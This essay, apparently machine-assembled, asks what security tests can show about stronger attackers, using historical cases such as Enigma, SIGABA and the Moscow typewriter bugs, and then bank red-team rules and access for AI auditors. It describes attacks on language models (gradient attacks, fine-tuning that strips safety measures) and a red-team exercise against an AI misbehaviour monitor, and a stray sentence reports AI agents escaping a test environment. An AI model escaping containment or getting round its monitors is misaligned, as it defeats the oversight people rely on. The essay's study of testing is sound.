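# What security tests can show about attackers stronger than the testers

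## What a security test shows, and about which attacker

In a security test, testers attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weak points before someone hostile does. They look for vulnerabilities, or flaws for short, which are mistakes in a program, setting or design that let an attacker break the system's security rules, for instance by reading another customer's files. Hospitals, companies and governments use the results to decide whether a system is fit to run. But the testers, who may be people or, more recently, AI systems, have limited skill, tools and time, and a later attacker may have more of all three.

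### How testers work

A penetration test is an authorized attack on a system, limited in time and scope, to find vulnerabilities. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approves companies to run these tests on public systems. Its *CHECK penetration testing* compares a test to a medical check-up that catches high blood pressure before it does harm. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), a handbook for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the process. After agreeing on rules and goals with management, the testers map the machines and services they can reach, compare what they see with databases of known flaws and their own experience, and then attack. A successful attack often reveals machines they could not see before, so they map again from the new position. Much of the skill is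 in combining flaws, since several minor ones on different machines can together give access that none of them gives alone.

A red team is a group of testers who play a chosen attacker against a whole organization or system. Scarfone and colleagues describe something very close to this, called covert testing, in which upper management knows about the attack but the computer staff do not. They say it covers little of the system. Covert testers normally get in through the most basic flaws they can find, don't try to list the others, and have to scan slowly to avoid being noticed. A successful red team therefore shows that one route works, while a failed attempt shows only that the team did not get in by the routes it tried while working slowly.

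Fuzzing automates the search for bugs by running a program on very many generated inputs to see which make it fail. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020) reports that Google had fuzzed its own and other people's software on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016, and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser this way.

Every such test assumes a threat model, a statement of who attacks and with what access, knowledge and resources. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defined theirs before attacking 12 defenses for language models, the AI systems that produce text. The threat model covers three attackers. The strongest has white-box access, meaning access to the system's design and internal values as well as its outputs. The second can send the model any input and see the scores it gives to possible outputs. The weakest sees only the finished text.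 All three have plenty of computing power, because the study tested whether the defenses work at all, not how much computing power it takes to break them.

Most testers are less explicit about which attacker they imitate, but one who starts from the open Internet is imitating an outsider, and one who starts with an ordinary user account is imitating a dishonest employee. Choosing the wrong attacker can leave defenders unprepared. *The worst truism in information security*, an essay on how defenders should spend their effort, warns of a team that plans for amateurs with borrowed tools and is then attacked by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service.

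### Three statements that sound alike

After a test that turns up nothing, people tend to move between three statements as if they were one:

- These testers found no attack.
- No attacker of a stated strength would find one.
- No attack exists.

The first statement is a test result, which anyone can check against the testers' records. The second is a bounded claim, meaning a security claim that names the attacker, effort and conditions it covers, such as "nobody working from the public Internet for a month with the tools now on sale will get administrator rights". The third is an absolute claim, with no limit on who attacks or for how long. A test can verify resistance only to the attempts the testers made, but even official wording can blur the differences between these statements. One definition in NIST's *penetration testing* glossary entry has the test verify how far a system "resists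 active attempts to compromise its security".

Herley (2016) explains in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that no test or other observation can show that a system is secure in an absolute sense, because that claim extends indefinitely into the future. A single break-in, however, is enough to show that a system is insecure. He mentions that he used a six-letter lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. That record is equally consistent with nobody being able to guess the password and nobody trying.

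The same argument also applies to pessimistic claims. A year without a break can't refute the prediction that "someone will eventually break this" unless the prediction has a deadline. So the fact that nobody can rule out a stronger attacker doesn't show that the system is insecure. Testers can state the limits in the claim, then look for evidence for or against it.

A clean test result does not by itself establish even the bounded claim, partly because the attacker named in the claim usually works under easier conditions than the testers did. Scarfone and colleagues point out that testers run short of time, while attackers take as long as they need. Organizations also tend to rule out techniques that might crash a working system, but attackers have no reason to avoid them.

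Another reason is that a program can behave very differently on similar inputs. An engineer who tests a bridge at a few critical points can predict how the rest will behave, because steel under slightly more load bends slightly more. In a program, a single unusual input can trigger a path that a million ordinary inputs never reached. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, takes this comparison from the computer scientist John Rushby, who concluded in 1992 that tests give little ground for predictions about untested cases. Böhme thinks that newer statistics can do better than Rushby allowed.

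Böhme also describes a case in which nobody stated the bounded claim. He and his colleagues met a company whose fuzzer helps to certify medical devices, and asked what assurance a run provides when it finds nothing. The certification scheme didn't specify how much fuzzing was enough or how much risk of an undiscovered vulnerability was acceptable, so the individual researcher decided when to stop, mostly from experience. I wouldn't call that negligent, since Böhme says no statistical method was available for making that decision, but a patient with such a device can't tell which attacker it was certified against.

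### One route in, many to close

An attacker needs only one usable route into a system, so a defender has to close them all. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Anderson illustrates this with an imagined product that has 1,000,000 bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. The attacker, an Irish Republican Army member with a day job, can test for 1,000 hours a year. The defender, a British Army security officer, has 10,000,000 hours. After a year the attacker has found one bug. Anderson says the defender has found 100,000 and has a 10% chance of having found the attacker's bug, though his own inputs give 10,000 bugs and 1%. Either way, the defender has done 10,000 times as much testing as the attacker and has probably still missed the attacker's bug.

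Anderson's defender loses because there are so many bugs that two searchers rarely find the same one. Anderson considers some ways out. If only 1% of the bugs affect security, the attacker needs a hundred helpers, which changes little. A single repair, such as a better compiler, might remove a whole class of bugs. Designers could also make the security-critical part so small that testers can find every bug in it, though Anderson doubts that the market would reward them.

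*The worst truism in information security* disputes the slogan that an attacker needs to find only one flaw while defenders must find them all. It argues that finding and fixing bugs is only part of a security team's job, and that imperfect security is still very valuable. That seems right. An intruder who has used one flaw may need several more to reach anything valuable, and the staff may notice in the meantime. The asymmetry holds for complete routes to a target, which a single flaw does not always provide.

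### Attack as search

Testers and attackers both search for flaws, but at different speeds and with different methods. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and, for simplicity, that any one of them is enough to let an attacker in. Fifty are easy, and the tester finds each at a rate of 0.1 per day, which means ten days of work on average. Thirty are slow, with a rate of 0.001 per day each, or a thousand days on average. The remaining 20 are hidden, and the tester has no method for finding them.

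With a constant discovery rate *r*, the chance that a flaw is still undiscovered after *t* days is e^(−*rt*). After 30 days, that chance is e^(−3), or 5%, for an easy flaw and e^(−0.03), or 97%, for a slow one. The table gives the expected numbers for this search and for a second search, by an attacker 100 times as fast, after the owner has repaired everything in the tester's report.

| Flaws | At the start | Tester finds in 30 days | Left after repair | Faster attacker finds in 30 days |
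|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Slow | 30 | 0.9 | 29.1 | 27.7 |
| Hidden | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| All | 100 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 30.2 |

After a month of testing, more than half of the system's flaws remain, but it looks clean to the tester. The tester finds new flaws at a rate of about five a day on the first day and about one every four days by the thirtieth. Another month of testing would find only about three more.

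The faster attacker finds about 30 of the 52 remaining flaws, the first within about an hour. Thirty days at a hundred times the tester's speed equal 3,000 days at the tester's speed, so the tester would have reached the same flaws in a little over eight years. The tester would not find the hidden flaws however long the test continued. An attacker with a method that finds each of them at a rate of 0.1 a day will find one in half a day and about 19 in a month.

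An attacker can be stronger than the testers by being faster, by having new methods, or both. A faster attacker finds the same flaws sooner, through more people, more machines or more skill with the same techniques. An attacker with new methods finds flaws that the testers could not have found in any amount of time.

The constant rate is an assumption with a little evidence behind it. The *Conference Report* on COMPASS '96, a meeting on computer assurance, summarizes an experiment at Chalmers University in Sweden in which students tried to break into a system. Their times followed a roughly exponential distribution with a mean of four hours, which is the pattern a constant chance of success per hour produces. Results from students on one system are weak evidence for a general law, but the example uses the constant rate only for convenience.

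How the difficulty of the flaws is spread matters more. The example puts 30 of them at one level just beyond the tester's reach, which strongly favors the faster attacker. Böhme and Falk found a pattern less favorable to the attacker when they ran two popular fuzzers on almost three hundred programs. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the known flaws, but finding each additional flaw within a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines again.

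Böhme and Falk illustrate their law with an imagined case. Google stops finding new bugs after a month on 25,000 machines, switches to 100 times as many, and finds and fixes five more critical bugs. An attacker who then runs the same fuzzer for a month on 5 million machines, twice Google's enlarged fleet, has at most about a 15% chance of finding a critical bug that Google missed. If that holds, a defender who has searched hard enough has some protection against an attacker whose only advantage is speed. But Böhme and Falk compressed the timescale of recorded runs rather than running millions of machines, and their law covers only attackers who use the same fuzzer.

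Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* argues that twelve different fuzzers running for a month each should find more good bugs than one fuzzer running for a year, although the machine time is equal. This prediction comes from a model, not a measurement, but it agrees with Anderson's remark that different testers find different bugs.

Ordinary flaws can also stay hidden. Böhme notes that a fuzzer can trigger a vulnerability without recognizing it. A crash is easy to detect, but a program that gives a user more rights than he should have appears to be working normally. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) makes the general point with a fishing net. Every net lets some fish through, so it is more sensible to mend the net after each escape than to hope for a perfect one. Mending helps against the next fish of that kind but doesn't show how many other kinds there are.

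### What the attacker knows

Knowledge of the target also makes an attacker stronger. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers, one of which was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy could steal it without doing harm. This became Kerckhoffs's principle, under which designers assume that the attacker knows the design and let security rest on the key, the secret value that each user chooses. Nasr and colleagues follow this principle and add a similar assumption about computing power. In their view, a defense that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours should not count as secure merely because the attack takes some computation.

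Ordinary penetration testers, by contrast, often start without knowing the network's layout. Scarfone and colleagues say that the test from outside usually comes before the test from inside, because testers who already knew the layout would have an advantage that a real outsider lacks, making the result less valid. They are right if the aim is to imitate today's outsider, but the result then provides little evidence about an attacker who has bought, stolen or worked out the design. In the 100-flaw system, knowing the design would raise the discovery rates and could also make some of the hidden flaws discoverable.

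Evidence about a stronger attacker therefore has to face two separate questions, whether it covers someone faster and whether it covers someone with new methods. The main kinds of evidence are:

- case histories of defenses that satisfied their own testers and later fell;
- tests that give the testers extra access, time or inside knowledge;
- certificates that name the attacker they cover;
- statistical estimates of the flaws still undiscovered;
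- new tests by AI systems of software that people had already tested;
- experiments that vary the attacker's strength;
- the record of ciphers and hash functions under years of public attack;
- proofs, either that breaking a scheme means solving a hard mathematical problem or that code matches its specification.

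## Defenses that satisfied their own testers and were later broken

### A prize lock in a shop window

In 1790 the London lockmaker Joseph Bramah put a lock in his shop window with a notice offering 200 guineas (£210) to anyone who could make an instrument that would pick it. Nobody claimed the money for 61 years. How much that record shows about the lock's security depends on how many people tried to pick it, and accounts disagree. Mental Floss' *The Man Who Picked Victorian London's Unpickable Lock* mentions "many challengers". An article on the website of UK Bump Keys, a dealer in lock-picking tools, counts only one before 1851, who failed. According to Price's *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, the lock had gone so long without an attempt that Bramah's firm was surprised when somebody proposed one. The firm had a motive to describe the lock as old and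 neglected after it was picked, but people probably tested it very little during those 61 years.

A. C. Hobbs, an American locksmith in London for the Great Exhibition of 1851, wrote to the Bramah firm on 2 July asking to take a wax impression of the keyhole of its challenge lock. An agreement of 19 July gave him 30 days under a committee of three, according to Antique Box's *Bramah’s ‘Challenge Lock’*. He had to work on the firm's premises and leave the lock in working order, but could bring any tools he liked, as the Linda Hall Library explains. A dispute over whether the firm could try its own key in the lock stopped the work until 16 August. A week later Hobbs showed the lock open, after 51 hours of labor over 16 days, according to Amusing Planet's *The Invincible Bramah Lock* (2025). The firm paid the reward but complained about his method and the supervision.

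The committee was unhappy too, and fairly objected that no burglar could work like that. Hobbs refuted the notice, which set no limit on time or tools, but he didn't show that a burglar could open the lock in one night. However, he picked and relocked it repeatedly over the next few days in front of witnesses, so most of the 51 hours had presumably gone into studying the lock and making instruments. A second attacker with those instruments would have needed much less time. The firm refitted the lock with its newer improvements and put it back in the window with the same challenge.

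### The German inquiries into Enigma

Germany's armed forces studied the security of their main cipher machine, Enigma. It replaced each letter an operator typed by sending current through a set of wired wheels, which moved as he typed, and a plugboard whose cables swapped pairs of letters. A receiver who knew the starting settings, called the key, could reverse the process. The manufacturer advertised more than 15 million million possible substitutions for each letter, according to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*. The army tested its first Enigma in 1927. Later, German analysts concluded that an enemy would need about 30 messages sent on the same settings to attack the cipher, and that the plugboard would withstand every attack they knew, according to Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a declassified history from the US National Security Agency (NSA).

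By then Polish codebreakers were already reading Enigma messages. Ratcliff describes how they worked out the wiring of the wheels from intercepted signals and a few documents from a spy, built copies of the machine, and linked wheels together into "bombes", which checked possible settings far faster than people could. Before the German invasion they passed all this to the British and French. British bombes entered service in 1940 at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking center. Analysts there often had a crib, a good guess at part of a message's text, which they used to specify what a correct setting had to produce.

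In late 1939 German troops captured decrypted German messages from the Poles. The army's investigators found that operators were enciphering each message's starting position twice, which in some cases would reveal the key. Exploiting this would take a special machine or a very long run on punch-card equipment, and the investigators dismissed the attack because they doubted that the Poles had managed anything so large. In fact, the Poles had built such a machine. The Germans did change the procedure in 1940, and raised the number of plugboard cables from six to ten.

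The German navy held its own inquiry in the autumn of 1941, described in a Naval Submarine League digest of work by the historian Timothy Mulligan. In May the British had seized a naval Enigma from the submarine U-110 and cipher documents from German weather ships. By September they were reading messages to German submarines, or U-boats, 41 hours after transmission. Convoys began to slip past the U-boats, and on 27 September a British submarine appeared at a remote refueling point in the Cape Verde Islands where two U-boats were meeting. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, said that either the ciphers were compromised or someone had committed treason.

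The naval staff's report of 24 October took four incidents and looked for the likeliest source of British knowledge in each:

- The British had described U-boat positions in the Atlantic with surprising accuracy. Sightings and radio direction-finding, which locates a transmitter from its signal, could account for that.
- A single submarine at the refueling point hardly amounted to a trap, so it was probably on reconnaissance.
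- The British had captured another boat, U-570, probably with its Enigma. Its crew had had time to destroy the code books, and without them the enemy would need costly trial and error with little chance of success.
- A British shipping order seemed to reflect knowledge of U-boat patrols, but aircraft, sightings and good staff work could explain it.

The problem is that the incidents were judged one at a time, even though each explanation is reasonable by itself. Suppose each incident was three times as likely if the British were reading the cipher as if they were not. One such incident is weak evidence, but four independent ones multiply the odds of a broken cipher by 81. The true factor would be smaller because these four were not fully independent, since good direction-finding would help explain several of them. Still, an investigator who accepts any adequate innocent explanation for each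 clue can examine a great many clues without changing his mind. In the month of the report, all 15 Allied convoys evaded the U-boat lines. In *Search for Security*, a study of the navy's surviving inquiries, Ratcliff finds their methods flawed and says that investigators blamed enemy agents and, above all, Allied radar.

Although the navy had misdiagnosed the problem, its precautions helped for a time. A new U-boat cipher, Triton, used a four-wheel Enigma from February 1942 and kept the British out until December. But the naval staff again judged the cipher secure in February 1943, and in March 1944 they again attributed a suspicious attack to direction-finding. Later in 1944 the navy told a young lieutenant named Frowein to study Enigma's security. Within a few months he showed that 50 letters of guessed text were enough to break the key. The navy then ordered changes to the wheels, but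 they came too late to matter.

Ratcliff describes the Germans' belief in Enigma as stubborn, while Meyer thinks that by 1944 they were acting as if they knew the Allies were reading it. They restricted what users could send on it and spread traffic over many keys. The two accounts are fairly compatible, because the measures Meyer describes mostly guarded against traitors and captured keys. The Germans also moved secret messages to a cipher teleprinter that they trusted completely, but the Allies were reading that too. Heinz Bonatz, a former head of German naval codebreaking, still insisted in 1970 that nobody could have read naval Enigma regularly. One of his reasons was that the Allies would never have kept quiet about it, but they did until 1974.

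Weierud and Zabell (2019), in *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII*, found that some of Germany's best mathematicians worked on ciphers, so lack of talent doesn't explain the failure. But the country used them badly, and its six major cipher organizations cooperated little. The Allies had specialist teams attacking their own side's ciphers, according to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security*. Their experience shows that an inquiry of this kind can succeed. After heavy convoy losses in March 1943, they examined their own naval cipher, correctly concluded that the Germans were reading it, and changed it in June.

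### The typewriters in Moscow

From 1976 to 1984, Soviet intelligence copied text from electric typewriters in the American embassy in Moscow and, for part of that time, the consulate in Leningrad. *Learning from the Enemy*, an NSA history of the case (Maneki, 2012), counts 16 bugged machines. A sensor inside a metal bar detected the movements of the parts that positioned the typing ball, and a transmitter radioed the data to a nearby listening post.

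American security teams inspected the buildings throughout this period. In 1978 they found an antenna in the embassy chimney but never worked out what it was for. That year a technician examined the typewriters. He assumed any alteration would be in the power supply, so he x-rayed only the switch, the motor and the motor's start capacitor. Maneki says he missed the bugs because they ran on batteries at the time, but by her own dates a bug powered by the typewriter had left for Moscow in November 1977.

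The bug's designers evidently knew how the Americans searched. They put its signals in the same frequency band as Soviet television stations, where American receivers would overlook them, and filtered out the harmonics that another of the inspectors' instruments was meant to detect. The bug transmitted in bursts too short for the inspectors' equipment, much of which dated from the 1950s, and its operators could switch it off while inspectors were in the building. A clean sweep was therefore very weak evidence that there was no bug, because the attackers had planned for that result and could produce it at every inspection.

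Crypto Museum says the French found a bug in a teleprinter at their Moscow embassy in January 1983 and warned the Americans. The NSA replaced most of the electronic equipment in the US embassy and shipped eleven tons of it to the United States, where about 25 people examined it. On 23 July 1984 a technician noticed an extra coil on a typewriter's power switch, x-rayed the whole machine and found a bug. Many of his colleagues had expected to find it in cipher equipment. He attributed the discovery to luck, but the switch was one of the parts his predecessor had x-rayed on an earlier model in 1978, so repeating that inspection on this model might well have revealed the coil.

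In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment that the company had treated as isolated and reached Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's technical report that August.

### A machine with no known wartime break

The United States had its own machine with wired wheels, SIGABA. *The SIGABA / ECM II Cipher Machine* (Mucklow, 2015), another NSA history, traces SIGABA's design to a successful attack on an earlier machine. In the 1920s the US Navy asked the Army cryptologist William Friedman to assess a machine invented by Edward Hebern. Friedman deciphered every message the Navy sent him. Hebern's wheels advanced in a regular pattern, so Friedman could treat most of the machine as fixed and solve it one wheel at a time. He concluded that a secure machine needed wheels that moved unpredictably, and proposed driving them with punched paper tape.

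Friedman's assistant Frank Rowlett, who had the tedious job of making the tapes, suggested using a second set of wheels to move the first. Friedman refused for months to hear him out because he believed any machine that generated its own movements must be breakable. He finally listened in 1935 and changed his mind overnight.

The designers' tests may not have been able to distinguish SIGABA from Enigma, because the Navy trusted SIGABA for much the same reasons the Germans trusted Enigma. One reason was the number of settings. Five moving wheels with 26 positions each give 26⁵, or 11,881,376, starting points, against 26³, or 17,576, for Enigma's three. But Enigma also had an enormous number of settings once the Germans counted the plugboard and the choice of wheels, and the bombes made it unnecessary to try them all. A count of settings measures only the work of trying every one, which an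 attacker with a shortcut can avoid. The Navy also believed that the wheels' irregular movement ruled out every known analytical solution, but German experts had said much the same about the plugboard and the attacks they knew.

Enigma's wheels moved regularly, as did those in Hebern's machine, so a tester with Friedman's experience of that machine had a specific reason to distrust Enigma and prefer SIGABA. That reason is better evidence than either side's failure to find an attack, but it covers only the weakness Friedman already understood. Mucklow says that neither Friedman nor Rowlett knew at the time how far ahead their design was.

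Most of the evidence that SIGABA resisted attack came from the enemy, after the fact. A German signals unit's war diary records that American machine traffic, almost certainly SIGABA's, was under study in March 1944, and that the unit decided in September to stop because the work was unproductive. In intercepted messages, the Japanese complained of poor results against American systems. Mucklow adds that captured German codebreakers, who talked proudly about their other successes, would surely have mentioned breaking SIGABA. Bonatz made the same argument for Enigma, which had been broken, so the diary deserves more weight than the codebreakers' silence.

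Official descriptions of SIGABA's record vary in caution. The US Department of Defense (2022) says that there is "no known instance" of anyone breaking a SIGABA message. NSA's *SIGABA/ECM* (2021) calls it the only machine system of the war to remain completely unbroken. Mucklow's own account casts doubt on "only", because the Germans made no progress against the British Typex machine either. Erich Hüttenhain, a leading German cryptologist, told his interrogators that his side had made no great effort because Typex resembled Enigma, which they believed was unbreakable. Typex's clean record, rather like that of the lock in Bramah's window, is therefore weak evidence of its strength.

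The two sides also handled doubt about their machines differently. Late in the war the Americans wrongly suspected that someone had physically compromised SIGABA, and made new wheels for all 10,060 machines. The Germans had a wheel with adjustable notches ready for production in February 1943. It would have made Enigma's movement less regular, but they postponed it because they still considered Enigma secure.

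### Effort and imagination

Testers can fail through lack of effort, when they have a method that would find the flaw but don't apply it for long enough or in enough places. They can also fail through lack of imagination, when the right method or target never occurs to them. The lock was clearly a case of too little effort, since nobody of Hobbs's skill had spent a fortnight on it before.

German cryptologists were capable of finding an attack on Enigma. They had half found one in 1939, and Lieutenant Frowein later needed only a few months to find one. But they did not imagine an enemy who would pay for the machinery, so for years nobody thought the work worth even that much of a lieutenant's time. The technician of 1978 also had the means to succeed, an x-ray machine that could have revealed the bug, but with another month and the same assumption he would only have x-rayed more motors.

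So the two failures are hard to separate in practice, because testers' assumptions determine where they spend their effort. The distinction still affects the remedy, because extra hours don't supply a missing method. For that, owners need evidence that changes the testers' assumptions. It came from outside in both cases, through captured decrypts in Warsaw and an ally's warning in Moscow. Even such evidence may not be enough. The Germans questioned captured Polish officers about Enigma, but the officers didn't know the details of the method, and the investigators went back to believing the machine was secure.

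### Which cases get written up

These cases show that competent owners can test a defense, approve it and be wrong for decades. They don't show how often this happens, because they aren't a random sample. Historians write about spectacular failures, not locks that nobody ever picked, and they can't write about breaks that nobody has discovered. The same bias affects collections of certified chips, machine-learning defenses and computer-age ciphers that attackers later broke.

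You can't tell from famous breaks how often approved defenses fail. If owners approve 1,000 defenses, the error rate is 2% if attackers break 20 of them and 60% if they break 600. The same ten breaks could become famous in either case, so someone who read only those ten histories couldn't tell which rate was correct. To estimate the rate, someone would have to list the defenses when they passed their tests and then follow all of them, including the ones that attract no attention.

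Even such a list would miss the breaks that attackers keep secret. A historian who made one in 1970 would probably have counted naval Enigma as a success, on the word of the man who had run German naval codebreaking. Strong attackers have the most to gain from silence, since their access lasts only as long as the owner trusts the defense. The Allies kept their success secret for almost thirty years after the war, and the Soviet bugs were discovered only because the French had found one planted on them. Published cases therefore probably underrepresent attackers stronger than the testers.

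## Giving testers extra access, time and inside knowledge

The usual remedy for weak testers is to give them advantages that a real attacker would have to obtain. A system's owner can show them the source code, let them start inside the network, or pay for more weeks of testing. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), which sets rules for testing banks, explains that a real attacker may have months to prepare and can ignore the law, and that knowledge of the internal network is often the hardest thing for honest testers to get. It therefore allows the bank being tested to give testers information that an advanced attacker with more time and no scruples could have found.

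### Source code and a start inside the network

A tester who has only the running program must guess from its responses what happens inside. With the source code and design documents, he can read the security checks and go straight to the ones that look weak. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that attackers have this knowledge too.

Testers can also start with an ordinary employee's account or a machine on the internal network, as if an attacker had already got in. Security teams call this assumed breach. It saves the weeks testers would have spent getting in, and it also covers attacks by a dishonest employee. It doesn't test the outer barrier, though, so checking that requires a separate test.

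### Help for a team that is stuck

European bank tests can combine the two approaches by letting the team try the outer barrier and helping it past if it fails. In a TIBER-EU test, a red team attacks the bank's live systems while only a small "control team" inside the bank knows about it. Threat intelligence specialists first work out who is likely to attack the bank and how, and the testers then follow at least three scenarios toward agreed targets, called flags. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires important financial firms to undergo such tests at least every three years, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025). Where the two sets of rules differ, DORA and its technical standards take precedence over TIBER-EU, according to the ECB's (2025) guide for the banks it supervises.

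The help is called a leg-up. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) defines it as assistance or information for testers who can't advance on their own and have no other reasonable alternative, including for lack of time or resources. It may be a fact about the target or access to a system. The testers' plan lists the leg-ups they expect to need, with deadlines. The control team prepares them so that it can hand them over without raising an alarm. The control team and the authority's test manager must both approve each leg-up, and the ECB wants each one logged.

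Suppose a bank has three barriers in a row, and the testers need ten weeks on average to get through each, with a constant chance of success each week. The rules require at least 12 weeks of active testing. In 12 weeks without help, the testers have a 34% chance of reaching the third barrier and a 12% chance of getting through it. An attacker ten times as fast would get through all three in three weeks on average. If the control team lets stuck testers past the first barrier after four weeks and past the second after eight, they always have at least four weeks to test the third.

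The log matters because the ECB says a team may be stuck either for lack of time or because the bank defended itself successfully. If the team ran out of time, a faster attacker would probably have got through. If the bank stopped it, the failed attempts are evidence that the barrier works, and they should stay in the record after the team gets a leg-up. The ECB says these tests don't end in a pass or a fail, which is sensible, since a team that "reached the payment system" may have done so with access the bank gave it.

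To keep up the quality of the testers, the Commission also requires an external red team to have a manager with at least five years' experience in this kind of testing and at least two other testers with two years each, though a bank may make documented exceptions. One scenario may be based on a future, even fictional, threat, which is the closest the rules come to covering an attacker with unknown methods. But the control team must consider whether the testers think a scenario is feasible, so a threat that the testers don't know how to imitate is unlikely to be chosen.

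### Chips with known secrets

Evaluators of smart-card chips work in approved laboratories and typically have about three months for a new chip. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lets them use special samples that no customer would receive. ENISA's draft rules, *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), define a "sample with known secrets" as a chip whose key or PIN the evaluators know or can choose. One common attack is to measure the chip's power consumption while it calculates and try to work out the key from the variations. An evaluator who already knows the key can see at once whether the bits recovered so far are right, then stop and estimate how long the rest would take. An attacker who has a few wrong bits and can't tell which ones they are might never finish.

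An "open sample" lets evaluators run their own software on the chip without some of its protections. Suppose they want to disturb a calculation with a flash of light so that the chip reveals its key. They have to find the right spot, moment, energy and beam width, and an ordinary chip may permanently disable itself when it detects the attack, so the search could use up many chips. They can look for weak spots on an open sample without destroying it, then use what they learn to attack the real product.

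ENISA also requires evaluators to rate the effort of the attack twice, once as they carried it out and once as they think an attacker would have to do it without special samples. Normally the lower rating counts. But if the attack would not be practical without the sample, the evaluators discard the rating that used it, provided the sample isn't publicly available and the maker formally states that users can't reach the same function on chips in the field. This keeps attacks that work only in the laboratory from counting against makers. It also makes the result depend on the evaluators' opinion of what is practical for someone else, and opinions of that kind were wrong about Enigma.

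### More weeks and bigger prizes

Extra time is the simplest kind of help, but an unassisted team gets little from it once it has found the easy flaws. In the example of the system with 100 flaws, the team found only about three more in a second month of testing.

A larger prize works differently because it can attract people with methods the first team lacked. Bramah's 200-guinea prize eventually attracted Hobbs, but only after going unclaimed for 61 years. An unclaimed prize is hard to interpret, partly because someone whose method is worth more than the prize to a criminal or an intelligence service has a good reason not to claim it.

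### What outside evaluators of AI models may see

People have had the same argument about access to AI models. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that auditors learn too little if they can only send a model inputs and read its outputs, which is called black-box access. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and a finite number of queries can't rule out a failure without further assumptions. As far as the public knew, black-box access was most of what outside auditors of the leading private models had at the time.

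With white-box access, a program can run a gradient attack, which calculates how each small change to an input would push the model toward a failure and alters the input accordingly. Without the model's internal values, the program has to estimate those effects from many queries. White-box auditors can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further. Research cited by Casper and colleagues had shown that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo a language model's safety measures, so auditors can use it to find out what the model can still do without them. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documents, training data and the results of the company's own tests, partly so that the auditors could concentrate on what the company had missed.

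*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access carries fewer risks than stronger access and shows how the system would behave in practice. The two works disagree less than their titles suggest, since the minimum may not be enough, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when auditors need more.

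Two years later, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators were still often limited to black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, and had days rather than weeks for testing. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means. To make the term more concrete, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, from outputs and minimal information to full internal access and comprehensive information. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers still decide what evaluators get, and access to model internals is highly limited.

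Some evaluators have had more access. For the pilot study *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, use their most capable internal models and see the models' raw written reasoning. They also shared a wide range of non-public information. This is much better than reading outputs alone, although METR's list of what it received doesn't mention the internal values that a gradient attack needs. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its risk report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also describes a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned AI behavior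 and found a number of new vulnerabilities.

These arrangements matter because attackers can have more time than testers. Once a company releases a model, anyone with an account can query it for as long as the company keeps it running. So finding no vulnerabilities in a few days of black-box testing is only weak evidence that even an attacker with the same access would fail.

### Speed without method

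Access to the source code can make up for a tester's lower speed. Suppose that in the 100-flaw example it makes the tester 100 times as fast, so that he matches the attacker, who doesn't have the code. In 30 days he then finds all the easy flaws and, on average, 28.5 of the 30 slow ones, compared with fewer than one slow flaw without the code.

That is a huge improvement, but the attacker can still expect to find 1.4 of the remaining slow flaws in a month. The tester has to be ahead of the attacker, because two equally fast searchers don't find flaws in the same order. With the source code and a second month, the tester would reduce the number of slow flaws the attacker can expect to find from 1.4 to 0.07, so extra time helps far more when the tester also has good access. The 20 hidden flaws remain in every case, because the tester has no method for finding them.

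In much of the evidence on AI models, too, access to a model's internal values mostly saves work. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones. They also note that some of the most effective attacks on closed models began as gradient attacks on an open model, which researchers then tried on the closed one.

But they also say that white-box programs find different kinds of attack, such as strings of text that look like gibberish and that human testers would be very unlikely to think of. So access makes testers faster, and it can also let them use a method they already know but couldn't apply from outside. In the example, a team could then find a few hidden flaws, but only if it had the method ready.

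Access doesn't help a team that lacks the necessary method or wouldn't think of using it. The technician who inspected the Moscow typewriters in 1978 had full access to them but x-rayed only the parts where he expected a bug.

Owners would like to know how much skill a given amount of access can replace. ENISA's attack-potential score, which measures the effort an attack takes, comes closest to showing this because it adds up points for both. For the work of developing an attack, an open sample that the maker guards as "sensitive" counts for five points, the same as an expert's skill or more than a month of work. But ENISA bases its scheme on evaluators' experience and industry advice, so these values are agreed rather than measured. The points for a sample also reflect how hard it would be to obtain, not how much it helps the person who has it. To measure how much skill access can replace,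 researchers would have to give teams of different skill different amounts of access to the same system and compare what they found.

The bank tests don't provide a rate either. The ECB lets each bank decide how much to tell its testers and in what detail, so two banks with equally clean reports may have faced teams of very different effective strength.

### Assuming that a barrier has already fallen

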